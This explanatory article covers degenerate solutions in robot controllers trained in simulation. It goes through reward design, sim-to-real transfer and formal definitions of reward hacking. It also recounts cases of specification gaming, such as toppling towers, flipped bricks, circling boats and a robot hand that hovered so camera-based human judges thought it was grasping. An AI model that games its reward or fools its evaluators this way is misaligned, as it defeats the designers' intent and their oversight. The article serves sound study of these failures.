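# Degenerate solutions in low-level robot controllers trained in simulation

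## How a robot controller is trained in simulation

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. For decades engineers wrote controllers by hand from the equations of motion, and many still do. Over roughly the past ten years, a second method has become common for robots that walk or handle objects. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot, define a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing, and let a computer search for a controller that makes the reward large. The learned controller is called a policy and is usually a neural network. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) reduces the method to four steps: build a simulation that matches the real world, encode the wanted behaviour as a reward, train a policy, and put it on the robot.

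The search can also return a degenerate solution, a policy that scores highly in training without doing what its designers intended. How that happens depends on the details of the training loop, including how many times a second the policy acts.

### One training step

In *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained policies for the Unitree A1, a dog-sized robot with four legs and three motors in each. The policies take 48 numbers as input at every step. Nine give the body's velocity, its rate of rotation and the direction of gravity relative to it. Another 24 are the angles and angular velocities of the twelve joints, and 12 more are the policy's previous output. The last three are the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate the operator requests. The network is small, with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and it outputs twelve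 numbers, one per motor.

What those twelve numbers mean depends on the action space, the set of commands a policy may give. In the usual arrangement each number shifts the target angle of one joint away from a standing posture. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which is a fixed formula and learns nothing, then converts the target into a torque, the twisting force at the joint:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

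Here $q$ is the joint's current angle, $\dot{q}$ is its angular velocity and $q_{\text{des}}$ is the target angle. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second acts like a damper that resists motion. The gains $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the spring's stiffness and the damper's strength.

For their joint-position policy Chen and colleagues used gains of 20 and 0.5, and multiplied the network's output by 0.25 before adding it to the standing posture. Suppose a thigh joint stands at 0.8 radians and the network outputs 0.8. The target is then 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.0 radian. If the joint is at 0.7 radians and already moving towards the target at 2 radians per second, the torque is

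$$\tau = 20 \times (1.0 - 0.7) - 0.5 \times 2 = 5 \text{ newton-metres},$$

well inside the A1's safe range of ±33. This policy issues a target 50 times a second while the PD controller recomputes the torque 200 times a second, so each target produces four torques. Five milliseconds later the joint has moved another 0.01 radians and, at the same speed, the torque has dropped to 4.8. These settings are still current: *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) has the same gains and the same factor of 0.25 for a newer Unitree robot, and *PACE* (2026) gives the same law as common practice for four-legged robots.

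A physics engine then calculates, from the torques, gravity and the contacts with the ground, where every part of the robot will be a moment later. Each time step has to be short or the simulation becomes unstable. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used four steps of 0.005 seconds per command. *Kamino* (2026), a more recent simulator, uses five steps of 0.004 seconds. Both give 50 commands a second.

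The rest of the step is bookkeeping, but its order affects the reward a policy can receive. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training framework in which the program first checks whether the robot has met a stopping condition, such as touching the ground with the wrong part of its body. The program then computes the reward and returns any stopped robot to a starting pose. Next, it may draw a new speed request or push the robot, and finally it assembles the sensor readings for the next command.

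### The reward and the episode

A reward for walking is nearly always a weighted sum of simple terms. A convenient specimen is Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a public test environment in which a simulated person with 17 torque-driven joints should walk forward as fast as possible without falling. With its default weights, the example walking reward at each step is

$$r = 5\,u + 1.25\,v_x - 0.1\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - c.$$

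The first term rewards staying up, where $u$ is 1 while the torso's height is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres, and 0 otherwise. The second rewards forward speed $v_x$ in metres per second. The third penalizes effort, where $a$ is the list of 17 commands. The term $c$ is a small penalty for hard contact forces.

Each of the 17 commands lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so the effort penalty can never exceed 0.1 × 17 × 0.16, or about 0.27 per step. A robot that stands motionless receives 5 per step as a bonus for staying up. One that walks at 1 metre per second receives 6.25 before penalties, and four fifths of that is the same bonus. Training uses the reward the code computes, which may differ from the one the designer wrote down. According to Gymnasium, a bug in version 4 of this environment kept the contact penalty at zero.

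Published rewards vary a good deal around this pattern. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) got a small four-legged robot to gallop with two terms, the distance covered minus 0.008 times the energy used. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) uses four terms for a one-legged robot. Two reward it for not falling and for moving at a target speed of 1 metre per second, and two penalise torque and walking with the knee bent backwards. Chen and colleagues used twelve terms for their torque policy. Where an operator steers the robot, the speed term usually rewards closeness to the requested velocity instead of speed itself. Rudin and colleagues use $\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the error in metres per second, so before weighting, a perfect match gives a reward of 1 and an error of half a metre per second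 gives 0.37.

An episode is one run from a starting pose to a reset. In *Humanoid* it lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.015 seconds each, 15 seconds in total, but it ends early if the torso leaves the permitted range of heights. This is called early termination. Tan and colleagues stopped an episode when the body tilted by more than 0.5 radians, and Rudin and colleagues stopped one when the body touched the ground. Early termination saves computing time on fallen robots, and it also reduces the total reward a robot collects if it falls. The example walking reward has no term that penalises falling directly, but a robot that falls loses the 5 points it would have collected on each remaining step.

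Training therefore aims at the total over an episode and not at the reward of any single step. The quantity is the expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random starting poses, pushes and commands used in training. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 control steps a second. A reward one second ahead then counts for 61 per cent of its value and a reward ten seconds ahead for less than 1 per cent, so training a walking policy this way in effect optimises its rewards over the next few seconds.

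### Two ways to use the score

Reinforcement learning improves a single policy from the rewards it samples. During training, the policy network outputs a range of commands around a central value, and the program draws one at random. The algorithm then changes the network's weights slightly so that draws that led to more reward than usual become more probable. The basis for this comparison is a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict the return from the robot's present situation. The most common algorithm in this field, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much one update can change the policy.

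Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots at once and updated the policy after every 24 steps, which produced 98,304 commands and their rewards. They made 1,500 updates in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), using about 147 million commands, or 34 days of robot time. The result also depends on how the program handles the end of an episode. The critic can learn to predict falls, but it can't predict when an episode will reach its 20-second limit, because the policy's input contains no clock. If the program assigns zero future reward in both cases, the critic learns wrong values. Using the critic's own estimate of future reward at time-outs raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

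Evolution keeps a population of whole controllers, runs each one through a trial, and gives it a single score, called its fitness. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. With the example walking reward, reinforcement learning can use the fact that a push of the left leg was followed by more speed than the critic predicted, whereas evolution uses only the total for the trial and can't tell which commands raised it. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) treats gradient-based methods, which compute a direction of improvement for the weights, and gradient-free methods such as evolution as two ways of searching for the best policy parameters. In both, the designer specifies the desired behavior only through the score and the rules of the simulation.

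### From torque to instruction

A command can be anything from a motor's torque, at the lowest level, to an English sentence, at the highest. Above the lowest level, other software has to convert each command into one for the level below.

| Command | Example | Typical rate | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 5 newton-metres at the left thigh | 200 to 1,000 times a second | the motor's electronics |
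| Joint position | left thigh to 1.0 radian | 50 to 200 times a second | a PD controller |
| Body velocity | forward at 0.6 metres per second | often constant for seconds | a walking policy |
| Route | round the table to the counter | when the path or the goal changes | a path follower |
| Instruction | "Carry the bowls to the counter" | every few seconds or slower | a planner or language model |

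A low-level controller is a policy on one of the first two rungs, or one that commands joint velocities: its output goes to the joints many times a second. A high-level policy commands whole movements, goals or steps of a plan and leaves the joints to another controller. Body velocity is where the two meet, since the same three numbers are the output of a high-level policy and an input to the walking policy beneath it. (Engineers also call the PD loop itself "low-level", which can confuse; it is not a policy, because nobody trains it.)

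How much the policy has to learn depends on the kind of command it issues. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) explains that a policy issuing torque commands has full control of a robot arm, but must also handle the arm's geometry and dynamics by itself. A hand-built controller between the policy and the motors takes over part of that work. In the paper's experiments, the policy issued commands 60 times a second, and the controller on the real arm ran 1,000 times a second.

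Some robots now use several levels of control at once. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers in the company's humanoid robot. The top layer interprets scenes and language and sets goals, the middle layer turns camera images and touch data into joint targets 200 times a second, and the bottom layer sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second to keep the body balanced. In Figure's demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 actions. That is about one action every four seconds, and each involves thousands of motor commands.

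### Why engineers simulate, and what happens on the real robot

A policy at the start of training moves almost at random. On a real robot this causes falls, which can break something and require a person to stand the robot up again. Tan and colleagues gave these reasons for training in simulation, which they called "faster, cheaper and safer". *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports that moving physics simulation onto GPUs cut training times from days to hours. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka and colleagues report about 417,000 steps a second for one four-legged robot on flat ground, on a single data-centre GPU. At 50 commands a second, that is 2.3 hours of walking for every second of computing. Figure trained its bottom layer in more than 200,000 parallel simulations, while Bora used 2,048 simulated robots on a laptop.

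Fast training also matters because designers rarely get the reward right the first time. They watch what the trained robot does, change a term or a weight, and train again, so a run of ten minutes allows many more corrections than a run of ten hours.

Moving the finished policy to a physical machine is sim-to-real transfer. The obstacle is the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real behaviour, which appears as a loss of performance on the real robot. Usage varies a little. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep the term for the difference between the two environments and call its consequence the performance gap:

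$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|\, J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \,\right|$$

Tan and colleagues measure the reality gap as the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in reality.

The Minitaur robot shows how large the gap between simulation and reality can be and what can cause it. Training in the unmodified simulator produced a slow walk, but the real Minitaur fell immediately. The researchers traced the failure to two main errors. The simulated motors followed their targets in a way that real motors cannot, and the simulated sensors reported instantly, whereas the robot's control loop lagged by 15 to 19 milliseconds. After the researchers modelled the motors and the delay, training produced a gallop that reached 1.34 metres per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. A trot was faster on the robot, at 0.60 metres per second compared with 0.50 in simulation.

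For the trot, a better simulator was not enough to make every policy transfer. Tan and colleagues also used domain randomisation, which meant varying the simulator's physical parameters from episode to episode so that a policy could not depend on one setting. For example, they varied the robot's mass between 80 and 120 per cent of the measured value. With this and a reduced set of sensor readings, their three best controllers kept their balance for the full episode in all nine test runs on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that perfect simulation is unattainable, and that it is unnecessary if the policy tolerates the remaining differences between simulation and reality. A fall on the real robot does not prove that a policy is a degenerate solution. The first Minitaur policy did walk in simulation, but its training had never included a slow sensor or a realistic motor.

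## What counts as a degenerate solution

A degenerate solution scores highly in training while doing something its designers did not intend. The first Minitaur policy was not one, because it failed only on the real robot. Degenerate solutions are a kind of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally written without achieving the intended outcome. In their main example, a simulated robot arm that should have stacked a red block on a blue one flipped the red block over instead. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so a robot that exploits a bug in the simulated physics is also gaming its specification.

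What a policy scored in training, and what it did there, separate a degenerate solution from most of the things people confuse with it.

| | Score in training | Behaviour in training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerate solution | high | not what the designer intended | an arm flips the block it should stack |
| Poor local optimum | low | not what the designer intended | a humanoid stands still when it should walk |
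| Goal misgeneralisation | high | as intended, until conditions change | a robot heads for the wall where its charger used to be |
| Failed transfer | high | as intended | the first Minitaur policy |
| Welcome surprise | high | intended result, unforeseen method | a Go program wins with a move experts avoid |

### What it is not

A poor local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a much better policy exists. Under the example walking reward, a humanoid that stands still for a full episode collects 5,000 points, and one that walks at 1 metre per second collects 6,250 before penalties. Walking scores higher, as it should, so if training stops at a policy that stands still, the problem is in the search and not the reward. More training or a better algorithm may fix that, but neither will fix a clear case of a degenerate solution, where the unwanted movement scores at least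 as well as the wanted one.

The 2018 list *Specification gaming examples in AI* makes the same distinction. Its author wanted behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and acknowledged that the category is somewhat vague. It is vague partly because a score is only high relative to another score. The motionless humanoid earns four fifths of the walker's total, which would look respectable on a training curve. To judge that total, the designer needs the score of a policy that does the intended task, which nobody has early in a project.

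In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct and the policy earns it in training, but the policy has learned a different rule from the one the reward measures. Suppose engineers reward a four-legged robot for reaching its charger, and the charger is by the north wall in every training episode. A policy that always walks to the north wall earns the full reward. If someone then moves the charger, the robot still walks well but goes to the north wall. This is harder to catch than a degenerate solution, which is usually visible as soon as someone looks, because nothing in the training videos would seem wrong.

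By score alone, a welcome surprise looks the same as a degenerate solution. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line in a pattern that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Onlookers suspected an operator error, but AlphaGo won the game. Krakovna and colleagues put move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum and write that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. That seems right if "objective" means without asking anyone what they wanted. Move 37 counts as a welcome surprise because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, which is also what the score measured.

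Whether a solution counts as degenerate can depend on who is judging it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher testing a learning algorithm may welcome a loophole, since finding it shows that the algorithm works. The same loophole is useless to someone who needs the blocks stacked.

### Flaws in the objective and flaws in the environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of stories, sorts such cases by where the flaw lies. Either the reward is given for something other than the goal, or the reward is reasonable but the training environment has a bug or a missing rule that lets the policy bypass the challenge. The division helps in choosing a fix, since a flawed reward needs rewriting and a flawed environment needs a repair or an extra constraint. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy, because the reward and the environment define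 the task together, and they name two cases that could fall on either side.

In one case, simulated players learned hide-and-seek in a space that at first had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers changed both the environment and the reward, by fencing in the space and adding a penalty for leaving it. The other case comes from the video game StarCraft II. Policies that should have learned to fight ran out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program then took over and won battles for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified the same behaviour under flawed rewards if the researchers had penalised the handover instead.

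Labelling an unwanted behaviour by its repair reveals little about its cause. For robots, a more informative test is whether the behaviour would keep its score in a simulator with no physical errors. A tall body that earns points for speed by toppling over would keep its score, since real towers topple too. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly through a flaw in the reward or in the way success is judged. A body that errors in the contact calculation push along the ground would lose its score, which makes the behaviour a simulator exploit. (Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both.) By this test, exploiting a missing rule, such as a limit on how low the torso may sink, is also reward hacking, because perfect physics would not supply the rule.

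Repairing a simulator exploit can take more than fixing a bug. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They trace the failure to a false assumption about the simulator's physics, of a kind designers rarely write down because it never occurs to them.

### Two robots that kept their feet off the ground

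The definition is hardest to apply to movements that were unwanted but not forbidden. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation, so that if the robot was damaged it could search the repertoire for a gait that still worked. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for the best solution in each cell of a grid. Here the grid had six dimensions, each measuring the fraction of time one foot touched the ground, and the best gait was the fastest.

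*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a cell for robots that move with none of their six feet touching the ground. The team expected the cell to stay empty, but a robot filled it, and the video showed that it had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial in order to measure only the steady gait, so the flip didn't count against the robot.

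The second robot is a simulated humanoid. Its task usually ends an episode early if the torso drops too low, which makes learning easier. In 2024, Batra and colleagues were also collecting gaits that differ in foot contact, and they removed this cutoff to see what would happen. They told Dharna and colleagues that zero foot contact had seemed impossible. But the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself forward with its hips, torso and hands in the air, "kind of like it's gliding on the ground".

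Two published collections classify the hexapod differently. Lehman and colleagues list it among solutions that were unexpected but valid. Dharna and colleagues call it an exploit and compare it to the humanoid, which they place among the environmental flaws. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both collections, and Clune also helped build the hexapod's repertoire, so ignorance of the case can't explain the disagreement. *AI Finds A Way* also attributes the humanoid's glide to a bug in the physics engine, but the story as told includes no bug, only a rule that the researchers removed on purpose.

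Neither movement is degenerate given what each team was trying to do. Cully's team wanted a fast gait for every combination of foot contacts, and a gait that needs no feet might be useful to a robot with six broken ones. Batra's team asked an open question, and the movement they found was an answer to it. In a project to make a robot walk, both movements would be failures. The same movement can therefore be degenerate in one project and useful in another, depending on each project's purpose.

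It also depends on the rest of the score. Under the example walking reward, removing the cutoff would not be enough to make the hip-glide outscore walking. A low torso loses 5 points on every step, and each extra metre per second earns 1.25 points, so the glider would have to travel 4 metres per second faster than a walker to match its score.

A solution can be degenerate even if nobody ruled it out. Dharna and colleagues retell an account by Martin Riedmiller, whose team trained a policy to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor. The policy held the plasma stable for two seconds by using coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No rule forbade this, but the physicists asked the team never to do it again, and the team removed those coils from the action space and retrained the policy. Lehman and colleagues explain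 that such rules go missing because experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to exclude them. A designer's intention therefore includes the rules they would have set if asked. The best evidence of that intention is often how the designer responds to the result, as when Riedmiller's team removed the coils and Cully's team kept the elbow gait.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Intentions are awkward to calculate with, so theorists replace them with a second reward. The proxy is the reward that the program computes. The true reward is the one that would capture what the designer wants, whether or not anyone could write it down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With $J_1$ and $J_2$ for the expected returns under the two rewards, that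 means there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose the proxy is the example walking reward, without penalties or discounting, and the designer cares only about metres walked. A policy that stands still for the full 15 seconds gets 5,000 points and covers 0 metres. Another policy walks at 1 metre per second for ten seconds and then falls. It covers 10 metres and gets 6.25 points for each of about 667 steps, or 4,167 points. Standing still gets more points despite covering less distance, so the pair of rewards is hackable. This need not cause harm, because a policy that walks for the full 15 seconds gets 6,250 points and covers 15 metres, more than either of the others on both measures.

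Skalse and colleagues asked whether a careful designer could find a proxy with no such reversals. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, since it scores the attic alone (1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (0), although their true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom produces no reversal between any two sets of rooms.

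That safety no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected score of 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

The theorem generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their commands at random, two rewards escape hackability only if they put all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

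$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F_\pi(s,a),$$

where $F_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy gives command $a$ in situation $s$. In the space of these visit counts, each reward defines one direction of improvement. Unless two rewards share a direction, some change of behaviour goes up along one and down along the other, and the set of stochastic policies is continuous enough to contain that change. It does not help to consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, because that set is continuous in the same way. A finite list of policies is different. For any reward, there is then always another that orders the list differently, is not constant, and produces no reversal.

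Applied to a robot, the theorem implies that a hand-written walking reward will almost never be safe in this strict sense. Stochastic policies are the relevant kind because PPO draws commands at random during training. However, the proof assumes a finite number of situations and commands, and a robot's joint angles vary continuously. The definition also treats a reversal of a thousandth of a point the same way as a disastrous one, and it counts good behaviour that the proxy undervalues, such as the ten-second walk, as well as bad behaviour that the proxy overvalues. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

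### Proxies that stop tracking the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people come up with proxies in the first place. A designer pictures ordinary behaviour and picks a quantity that goes along with success in it. Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behaviour the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward $R$ across the situations and commands that occur under the base policy. This excludes absurd candidates, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

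$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is negative total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under human-like driving. Cars trained on the proxy parked on the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while everyone behind them waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

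The definition also yields a guarantee. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, and write $\Delta$ for the true gain and $\tilde\Delta$ for the proxy gain. Then

$$\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and commands departs from the base policy's, and is zero if they match. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. With $\chi^2 = 1$ the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With $\chi^2 = 4$ the bound is −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen.

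This fits walking robots well in one respect, since forward speed is a good sign of walking among robots that already walk, but not when a robot glides along on its hips. The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy that enters postures the base policy never visits, so it correctly excludes the gliding robot.

The difficulty is choosing the base policy. An untrained controller falls almost immediately. If that is the base policy, a robot that throws itself forward and lands two metres away has improved on it, so the definition doesn't count this as reward hacking. The base policy needs to be a competent gait, perhaps from a hand-written controller or recorded animal movement. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on traffic, a simulated pandemic, insulin dosing, a language model and a small grid world, but not on low-level robot control.

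Both definitions also leave out false physics. Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards in one world with one set of rules for what happens next, and so do Laidlaw and colleagues, who note that a separate line of work usually deals with errors in those rules. Imagine a simulated robot that vibrates across the floor at 3 metres per second because of a contact error. If the designer wants forward speed and the proxy pays for forward speed, the two rewards agree perfectly, and neither definition finds anything wrong. The real robot would stay where it was. Writing $\tilde R$ for the proxy and keeping both rewards in the same units, the designer's full disappointment has two parts:

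$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\tilde R) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R) = \big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,\tilde R) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,R)\big] + \big[J_{\text{sim}}(\pi,R) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi,R)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the error in the reward, which is the part the two definitions address. The right-hand bracket is the loss from moving to the real world, and it combines simulator exploits with ordinary transfer failures like the Minitaur's.

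### What a collection of stories can prove

Most known cases come from collections of anecdotes, and the way people assembled them limits their use. Lehman and colleagues wrote to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might seem unsafe, and approached some researchers directly. They published 26 stories, 16 of them new.

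One good example is enough to prove that a behaviour can happen, so a reader of the 2018 list reasonably valued its examples as a "proof of concept". Some examples also establish a cause, because the researchers changed one thing and the behaviour stopped. The hexapod and the humanoid show that both evolution and reinforcement learning can produce footless locomotion, so the fault is not limited to one kind of search.

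Collections of this sort don't show how often degenerate solutions occur. The 32 out of 90 is the share of stories that the editors liked, and nobody counted the training runs in which a robot walked as intended. The editors favoured surprising stories, so dull and familiar failures are probably missing too. Twenty-six chosen stories therefore can't support the conclusion by Dharna and colleagues that mischief is "the rule and not the exception". For the same reason, the collections can't show whether controllers that command joints go wrong more often than policies that command whole movements.

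Estimating how often rewards go wrong requires also counting the cases where nothing went wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt constructed proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings, according to Skalse and colleagues' summary of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Because the proxies were built to study the problem, this count doesn't show how often an engineer's ordinary reward goes wrong.

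## Rewards that pay for the wrong movement

A reward can favor the wrong movement even when the simulated physics is accurate. A proxy such as speed or height usually accompanies the movement the designer wants, but a different movement may score higher on that proxy. Designers usually respond by choosing another proxy, which may also have a loophole.

### Falling, somersaulting and flipping

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together. The bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks set the torque at each joint. For movement on land, as Lehman and colleagues recount, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed during a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or a snake-like crawl, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which kept them moving longer.

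Falling converts a tall body's potential energy into speed. If a rigid tower 10 metres tall tips over about its base, its centre of mass moves 5 metres sideways. That averages half a metre per second over ten seconds, with no work from the joints. A tower twice as tall would score about twice as much, and random changes add height more easily than they produce a working leg. Sims kept the speed measure and changed when it applied: each simulation now began with a period in which the creature could collapse, and only later movement counted. (This repair has its own risk. The hexapod that walked on its elbows had flipped over during a period that its fitness ignored.)

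Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and tried two measures of success. The first was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. It produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally also a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some scores increased almost tenfold, but the creatures with those scores did not jump. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air.

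If $z_i(t)$ is the height of block $i$ at time $t$, Krcah's second measure is $\max_t z_1(t)$, where block 1 is the one that started lowest. A stricter measure would be $\max_t \min_i z_i(t)$, the greatest height reached by whichever block is lowest at the time. A static tower would score nothing, nor would a somersault while the head was on the ground. A tall creature could still exploit this measure by pulling its foot up quickly while the rest of its body was falling, so that for a moment no block touched the ground.

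Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy commanded the velocities of nine joints, three of them in the fingers, 20 times a second. While the team was designing the reward, the arm learned to flip the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on it. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward was based on the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. They add that a fuller specification would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

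The published reward counts a brick as grasped when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table. Popov and colleagues argue that only an arm holding the brick can put it there. Most hand-written rewards similarly assume that only the intended movement can produce the measured quantity. This assumption failed for tall bodies in Sims's work and for pole-shaped ones in Krcah's.

A designer can ask people to judge the behaviour instead of writing the condition down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a policy's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the policy on it with reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the policy's experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*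 (2017), about 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and found the backflip it produced much less elegant.

In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead hovered between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding it. The judges, whose choices had replaced the reward formula, saw the scene from one viewpoint and could not tell how far away the hand was, so they rewarded how a grasp looked from that camera. The team added thick white lines to make depth visible, which solved this particular problem.

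### Rewards for partial progress

Designers often have a reward for the final outcome that is hard to exploit but cannot get training started. When Popov and colleagues rewarded only stacked bricks and began each episode with both bricks on the table, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never stack a brick. They therefore added shaping rewards for intermediate progress. At each step, the arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for having stacked it. A version with extra rewards for getting closer solved the task.

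Two other failures appeared. The arm sometimes learned a grip that earned the grasping reward but was useless for stacking. It also learned to hold on to the brick, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published values and 100 steps left in an episode, holding the brick earns 25 points. Stacking it earns 90, if the arm spends ten steps releasing it and earns nothing during them. Stacking is the better policy, but an arm that lets go and misses scores less than one that holds on. With these values, holding on would be a local optimum that better exploration could escape.

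Other shaping rewards change which policy is best. Suppose a four-legged robot has to reach a charger 10 metres away, and the designer gives it 1 point for every metre it gets closer but deducts nothing for moving away. If the robot walks in a circle 2 metres across, each lap brings it 2 metres closer, then takes it 2 metres further away, and earns 2 points. Walking straight to the charger earns 10 points in total, so the circling robot is ahead after six laps and can keep earning points.

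In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle with a reward of this kind, and it rode in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes this case. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a policy circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It did not finish the race but scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

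Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation $s$. When the robot moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these extras add up to

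$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing if the potential is bounded. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order alone.

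In the charger example, the potential can be minus the robot's distance from the charger in metres. If the robot starts 10 metres away, the extra reward adds up to 10 points whether it walks to the charger, circles for ever or stands still. Circling therefore no longer has an advantage, and the reward for reaching the charger determines which behaviour is best. Course solutions from Stanford prove the same result by showing that, in any given situation, the potential changes the value of every command by the same amount, so the best command is still the best.

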